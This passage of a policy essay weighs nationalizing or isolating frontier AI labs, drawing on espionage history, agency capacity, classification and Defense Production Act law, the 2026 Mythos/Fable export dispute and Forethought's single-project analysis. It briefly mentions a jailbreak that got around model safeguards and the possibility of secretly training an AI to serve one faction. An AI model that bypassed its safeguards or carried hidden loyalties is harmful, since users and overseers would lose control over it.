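| Cleared eventually | 162 | 380 | 617 |

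In the middle case, instant decisions would raise the number from 114 to 380. Admitting non-citizens on the same terms would raise it to 228 at today's speed, and doing both would raise it to 760. A faster process matters most in the first six months, but after that the citizenship rule excludes the most people.

These numbers are only a limited problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because he wants a core team of a few hundred, and the largest labs together could probably supply that many U.S. citizens. But the project would then be choosing researchers partly by citizenship, which the original Manhattan Project did not do. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

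### The stolen personnel records and later intrusions

In 2014 hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most background investigations. US officials blamed China. The hackers took records on about 22 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and the questionnaires on which applicants list their debts, drug use and foreign relatives. OPM's inspector general had warned about its security for years, but the agency had not fully introduced multifactor authentication, a measure RAND puts at SL1. OPM found and expelled one intruder that May but missed a second, who was using a contractor's login.

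Few of today's younger AI researchers would be in the stolen files, because most had not applied for a clearance before the theft. A national project would create a new file on each researcher who joined. Anyone who stole the new files would learn who worked on the project and which of them might be open to pressure.

Chinese hackers have had other successes since. By late 2024 a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December the Treasury Department disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into some of its unclassified computers through a software supplier. Another group, Volt Typhoon, kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that the FBI identified about 200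 victims, including a small-town Massachusetts utility where the hackers had access for ten months.

Most of these victims were private companies or local utilities, and the government systems were unclassified and connected to outside networks. The intrusions are therefore strong evidence against trusting ordinary federal computing with frontier models, but weaker evidence about isolated networks. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency. No loss of classified information is publicly known, which is roughly the result isolation is supposed to achieve.

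### Klaus Fuchs and other insiders

Isolation did much less to stop Klaus Fuchs. He came to the United States in 1943 with a group of British scientists, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

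General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to limit scientists to information about their own work. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole problem with one another. This probably sped up the bomb, but it also let the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs learn about work outside his own. An AI project would also have to choose between restricting what its researchers know and letting them discuss the whole problem.

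At least three Americans also spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, so barring foreigners would not have solved the problem. The third became publicly known only in 2019. A speaker at the NISPPAC meeting described a "thorough infiltration" of wartime government, industry and universities (NISPPAC transcript, 2026).

Four of the roughly 6,000 people at Los Alamos by 1945 are known to have been spies, or one in 1,500. At that rate, a project with 1,000 researchers would have a 49 percent chance of including at least one spy (1 − (1,499/1,500)^1000), while one with 300 would have an 18 percent chance. Vetting is stricter now, and few Americans feel the loyalty to a foreign cause that moved some scientists in the 1940s. But some spies at Los Alamos may never have been found, and China can offer money or threaten relatives. The calculation mostly shows the value of keeping the team small.

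A more recent case is closer to the theft of model weights. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied the agency's hacking tools from a network with no internet connection. An internal review estimated that he might have taken as much as 34 terabytes, enough to hold the weights of several frontier models. It found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the unit had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material, and might never have known if Schulte had quietly given it to a foreign government instead.

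### Secrets that held, and the powers only a state has

The government has also kept very large secrets. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and neither Germany nor Japan learned how close the project was to a bomb. The Air Force flew its first stealth fighter in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988. These successes are hard to weigh against the failures, since an undetected theft would be counted as a success.

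The government has several tools that companies lack. American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs as a spy by reading Soviet cables, although only in 1949, after he had passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Intelligence agencies may similarly be able to learn from sources inside China that someone has stolen a model, even when the lab's own records show no sign of the theft.

Another advantage is that it is usually easier to convict someone of leaking classified information than of economic espionage, the charge that failed against Linwei Ding. Ding got less than a year in prison for stealing Google's files, while Schulte got 40 years, most of it for the leak.

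The state can also investigate staff in ways that employers legally cannot. If a company in California hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant, the applicant can ask for a copy of the report, so someone suspected of working for China could learn why. Just Security suggests that the government could keep such information to itself and advise the company only on whether to grant access.

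Guarding a site is probably what the government does best, though not perfectly. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Oak Ridge nuclear weapons plant and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The government has since had years to fix the failures they exposed, and few companies have ever guarded anything a foreign army might attack.

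### The agencies in late 2026

If the labs became contractors, DCSA would inspect them as well as clear their staff. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that in fiscal 2025 the agency had 479 people and spent $163.2 million on industrial security, while overseeing more than 12,500 facilities. DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews that year. By its own baseline, 9,611 facilities had been due for a review in 2023, so it was probably reviewing only about half of those it should have. DCSA recorded 815 violations in 2025, most of which involved classified information on unclassified systems.

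A few frontier labs would add little to that workload, and DCSA could give them priority. Monitoring people after they are cleared may be harder. DCSA now runs continuous automated checks for signs of trouble, such as an arrest, but the backlog of uninvestigated alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Warnings about researchers would be of little use if they went uninvestigated for months.

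The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would not run a classified site, but it helps protect the power and water systems that any site needs. It has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, since January 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The administration wants to give it about $2.49 billion in fiscal 2027, $386 million less than in 2025 (McKay, 2026, *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA*). In August, CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, saying they were redundant. The agency is trying to rebuild, but in September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

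The government's center for testing AI models, CAISSI (formerly the AI Safety Institute), is tiny. IFP puts its funding at about $15 million in fiscal 2026 and estimates that even a limited version needs $26 million a year. Its head resigned in July after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration wants to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), but that would still fund only a small group of researchers at the salaries frontier labs pay.

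The best-known cuts have fallen on agencies that would play supporting roles in a secure project. The NSA would matter more than any of these agencies, but it does not publish its staffing or budget, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is ready.

President Trump addressed some of these gaps in a June memorandum by telling agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists and to start setting up a reserve of outside experts to call on when needed. A reserve might suit this work well because researchers would not have to give up their lab salaries permanently, though its members would also need clearances.

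### Speed and judgment

The government can build quickly when it treats something as an emergency. The first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in September 1944, less than a year after construction began. Aschenbrenner's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress went from doing almost nothing to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. He calls that response "late, crude, blunt", and expects the same for AI.

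The government normally moves much more slowly. Officials began the current overhaul of the clearance system in 2018 and plan to finish enrolling workers in continuous checks in September 2028. In the June memorandum, Trump gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to speed up their purchasing, so that their staff would no longer have weaker AI models than the public. An agency that struggles to buy newly released models would find it hard to keep a training cluster at the frontier, unless companies did most of the buying.

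Officials had to make a quick decision about frontier AI in June 2026, when a US company warned them that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's two newest models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for one of the models, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both.

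Commerce had a serious reason to act, and it corrected itself fairly quickly. But its order cut off access to the models for many of the people who understood them, while the company had a security flaw to fix. The officials running a national project would often face choices like this, with less time to decide and more at stake.

### Flawed, but compared with what?

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes "I am under no illusions about the government" and says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. But he argues that a private company facing an all-out Chinese operation would do even worse.

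The comparison is fair, and the OPM theft does not refute it, because Aschenbrenner proposes to protect AI the way the government protects nuclear weapons designs, which it guards very differently from personnel files. Classified networks have a much better public record against hackers than OPM or the telecommunications companies. But much of that advantage comes from isolation, and a company could also disconnect its own network.

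The government's advantage is less clear against insiders. Google took 19 months to discover the files Ding had taken, and the CIA discovered Schulte's theft only after about a year, through a public leak. Better vetting and the threat of a long prison sentence should still deter some people, and foreign intelligence might reveal a theft that the lab had missed. These are advantages over a company working alone, but they don't show that a government project could bring the risk of theft down to single digits, as Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert believed it could.

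The advantage would also be smaller if the project began in the middle of a crisis, because for most of its first six months it would have to rely on preliminary checks, which cover forms, fingerprints and a few records. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start a couple of years early, partly to leave time for security. Officials could begin clearing willing researchers now, while they remain at their companies, without first deciding whether to start a project.

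## Whether isolation requires nationalization

Defense contractors do classified work as private companies. They accept the government's security rules to keep their contracts, but frontier labs earn most of their money elsewhere. The nationalization debate is partly about how the government could make a lab accept isolation and partly about who should control very powerful AI. Advocates often treat these as one question, though someone could support isolating labs and still want them privately owned.

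### From voluntary standards to ownership

| Arrangement | Security the government could compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards and help | None | A lab can decline |
| Conditions on land, power or permits, as in Special Compute Zones | Whatever the agreement specifies, including an air gap | A lab can build elsewhere |
| Defense contracts | Clearances, SCIFs and secrecy for the contracted work | Commercial work stays outside |
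| A licensing law for frontier labs | Vetting, guards, inspections and isolation at every covered lab | Congress has to pass it |
| A merged consortium | Full isolation of the joint project | The labs have to agree, or Congress has to force them |
| Government ownership | Anything an employer can demand | Congress has to authorize it and pay for it |

Nuclear power, which Nevo cites as a precedent for vetting, shows that licensing can impose strict security on private companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on producing fissile material. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and their licenses now require armed guards and background checks. But federal rules exempt reactor owners from protecting against attacks by an enemy government, the attacker SL5 is meant to stop. A license for frontier labs would have to require more than a nuclear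 license does, and the government would probably have to supply much of the extra protection.

A consortium would face antitrust law, which normally discourages the largest companies in an industry from combining. A section of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. This section is one of the few parts of the act that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The defense would suit shared vetting or joint work on secure hardware better than a full merger.

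Moving from a consortium to government ownership would add little security. The government could replace managers who delay, but it could not make researchers stay. The limits on leaving that Aschenbrenner wants would have to come from employment contracts or a new law, whoever owned the lab.

### When a private discovery can become a state secret

Officials cannot simply stamp a lab's new training method Top Secret. The main rules are in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order that sets four conditions:

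- An official with classification authority makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official expects disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

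A better training method could easily meet three of these conditions, but it would not normally meet the second if a company developed it with its own money for its own products.

A defense contract changes this for the work it covers, because the company is then producing information for the government. If contractors, licensees or grantees produce information they think should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The four conditions still apply, so selling the Pentagon a chatbot would not make all of a lab's research classifiable. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, or to classify basic research with no clear connection to national security.

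These limits come from an executive order, so a president could rewrite them. The courts would then have to decide whether a president can impose secrecy on a private company's discoveries without a law from Congress. Researchers would have a strong free speech objection.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further, covering information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them even if the government neither owned nor paid for the work. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), an order on less sensitive information, treats the act as a separate basis for classification. Lawyers call information covered by the act "born secret", because a physicist's bomb design could be secret from the moment she wrote it down, even if she had never worked for the government.

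The courts have barely tested this idea. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI, which would protect private labs' algorithmic secrets without the government buying the labs. Deciding what the law covered would be difficult. Bomb designs have few civilian uses, but a more efficient training method might improve chatbots, drug research and weather forecasts. A definition broad enough to cover the next breakthrough would probably also cover a lot of ordinary computer science.

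Invention secrecy orders would do little to isolate a private lab. Under a 1951 law, a defense agency can have the Patent Office keep a patent application secret, even one from a private inventor. An order normally lasts a year, the agency can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, and a lab that wants to hide a training method would not apply for a patent on it. The orders also restrict only what the inventor discloses, and would not require the lab to add physical security.

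### What the government could order or buy

The Defense Production Act gives the president several ways to direct private companies. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the well-established power to prioritize government orders from the much less certain power to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government regularly gives its own orders priority, as the commission wanted for AI, and can also make companies accept contracts. The allocation power applies on whatever conditions the president considers necessary, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War.

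A demand has a stronger legal basis if the company already makes the product. Some agencies have interpreted the act as also letting them order things a company does not normally supply, but the text does not clearly authorize this. A federal regulation lets companies refuse such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

If the president ordered a lab to run the military's copy of a model in an isolated data center, the government could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, since the lab already sells the model. An order to move all the lab's research into a SCIF would be much harder to defend, because it would change how the lab develops products the government had not ordered. The president could also use the act indirectly, by reserving scarce turbines for labs that agreed to isolation, much as IFP proposed for its zones.

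A requirement to report on security would be easier to impose. President Biden used a different part of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Reporting would not stop espionage, but officials would learn which labs were vulnerable to it.

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend it by five years. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in October the administration announced it would use funding under the act to increase fuel production. This suggests the administration considered at least part of the act still in force.

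The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president seize property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to nationalize a lab would therefore almost certainly need a new law.

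The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the requirement probably covers training methods and model weights as well as buildings and chips. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). At that price, buying one lab would use about four years of an Apollo-sized budget, not counting guards or shielding.

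A security rule would usually cost the government less than buying a lab, because courts do not treat most regulation as a taking that requires compensation. A lab might still sue for compensation if isolation destroyed most of its business. The law therefore favors isolating labs through contracts and licenses rather than buying them.

### The Pentagon's threat and the Mythos dispute

Two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 showed how much pressure the Trump administration could put on a private lab. The first was over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. By then the administration had apparently dropped the threat, and it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" instead,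 Lawfare reported.

Rozenshtein points out that the two positions are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as essential to national defense and the other treats it as a danger. He also thinks the threat could work even if it would not survive in court, because a company may give in to avoid the uncertainty. A government seeking isolation could use the same pressure to make a lab protect its weights, but it could also use it to remove limits on what the models do.

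The second dispute was over the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Mythos was for selected users, while Fable was for the public and had more safeguards. A jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, had prompted the controls, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, which could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said it refused. He presented the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Other labs could reasonably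 conclude that refusing an informal request may bring a formal order.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique the company had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear process set out in law.

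The public evidence does not settle who was right about the danger. The report that prompted the order is not public, and both sides had a reason to describe it selectively.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it immediately needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but barred almost all foreign nationals. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a customer who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to the essay, that reply would probably fail because, under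 the department's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument.

The rules fit the weights much better. Commerce could probably require a license before a lab let foreign employees handle them, and could set security conditions for granting it. This would give the government real power over a private lab's internal security without nationalizing the lab. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude researchers the labs need and make foreign talent very difficult to recruit. The license requirement would also do nothing to stop a disloyal American employee.

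In late June, shortly before lifting the controls, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. According to Bove, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models for testing, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. The administration won these concessions in under three weeks without owning any share of Anthropic. But the promises mainly concern what customers can make a model do, and a lab could keep all of them while leaving its weights poorly protected.

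### One project or several

The best security argument for combining the labs is that one project would have fewer places to defend. It could put its money into one set of guards, networks and inspectors, and would probably get more attention from the intelligence agencies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note labeled as rough, accepts that this would make the weights harder to steal. But it argues that China would have more reason to steal them, and might try earlier, before the defenses were ready.

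Whether merging labs into one project lowers the risk of theft depends partly on whether the labs' risks are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that three labs have models of similar value and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to China. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab loses its weights is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent. A single project would then be safer even if its prominence doubled the risk at that site to 20 percent. But if all three labs use the same faulty chip and one attack works on all of them, the probability is only 10 percent, and merging them into a more attractive target would increase it.

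Methods are different, because a thief who gets into one of three labs learns only what that lab knows. Suppose each lab holds a third of the important secrets and has a 10 percent risk of theft. On average, China would get 10 percent of the secrets, the same as from a merged project with a 10 percent risk. But a single well-placed spy in the merged project might be able to take everything, unless strict compartments kept the teams apart.

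A merger would not necessarily reduce the number of people to watch either. Forethought points out that some weaknesses, such as having separate security systems, grow with the number of projects, while others grow with the number of staff and buildings. A single project that hired everyone from three labs would still have all their potential informants. Aschenbrenner's plan for a core team of a few hundred would reduce that risk considerably, but a private lab could also restrict its most sensitive work to a small team.

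Forethought concludes that a single project would be more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China. Criminals or a small state might be unable to break into a very secure site however much they wanted to, but China has the resources to mount a larger operation against a more valuable target. This is a problem for advocates of a national project, who mostly justify it by the threat from China.

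The note also sees no reason in principle why the government could not provide strong security to several labs, or require them to have it, though it acknowledges that it was not written by security experts. The main practical constraint would probably be the number of experienced staff, such as NSA testers and counterintelligence officers, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many labs they could cover. If there are only enough for one lab, the case for a single project is much stronger.

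### Who should be in command

Aschenbrenner would want a government project even if private labs were secure. In Situational Awareness, he argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon, and that a democracy should not leave it under the sole command of a chief executive. He thinks the head of a private lab could plausibly gain the power to overthrow the US government. Poor internal controls might also let an unvetted employee misuse the system unnoticed.

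He trusts public institutions more because they have a longer record. Courts, elections and military officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also expects decisions that no company should make alone. For example, a company's leaders might have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months when they have ambiguous evidence that a model is unsafe and intelligence that China has stolen the weights.

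This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to a chief executive, but a weaker one for a single project. Officers can refuse an illegal order because a government needs thousands of people to carry out anything large. If AI systems did much of that work, fewer people could refuse, and the restraint Aschenbrenner relies on would weaken just as the project became powerful.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several labs could, so the project and the government would check each other less. Someone might secretly train the AI to serve one person or faction, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. The public might also get worse access to advanced AI, because a project with no competitors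 would have little reason to sell its best models.

Rules could reduce these dangers, and Forethought suggests limiting the project's political lobbying and requiring openness about what its models can do. But rules are easier to abolish than competition, and Forethought questions what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own safeguards. Its guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The note puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher, and that competition between labs is a main cause, could use the same analysis to support centralization.

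By 2026 the debate had spread well beyond people worried about Chinese spies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as government shareholdings. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Thierer thinks all such plans rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He expects that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, which would hold back innovation. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

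Thierer's objection applies strongly to a merged consortium, which would remove competition at the frontier. It does not rule out isolation, because a security requirement for every frontier lab could be one of those general rules. In a separate piece on the June order, R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. A guarded facility would create a chokepoint for model weights, but not for the answers that paying customers receive.

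In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Thierer, also without relying on espionage. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men who threaten people's jobs, freedom and lives. He describes control of the companies as a "sovereignty question" that the public has to win. He argues that the government should take them over without compensating their owners, and that it could use the Defense Production Act to do so.

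Ackerman fairly objects that voters did not choose the people who run the labs and cannot remove them. But his legal route looks unlikely to work, because the act no longer includes its requisition power and the Constitution requires the government to pay. His plan also conflicts with his objection to the AI companies becoming part of the security state, since a takeover under a defense law would put them under the president and the officials who had just tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Public ownership would be more democratic only if Congress and the courts could control how the executive branch used it.

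Security and the dispersal of power can also conflict. To stop one lab from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Each sale would create another copy that China could steal. Someone who fears a coup more than theft might accept that risk.

Forethought offers two compromises. In one, a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and would share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would isolate the most expensive stage of training but still send valuable weights to many buildings. In the other, the labs would stay separate but would need a central body's approval before trying to train a significantly more capable AI. That body could refuse permission until inspectors had tested the lab's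 defenses, and the lab could remain privately owned.
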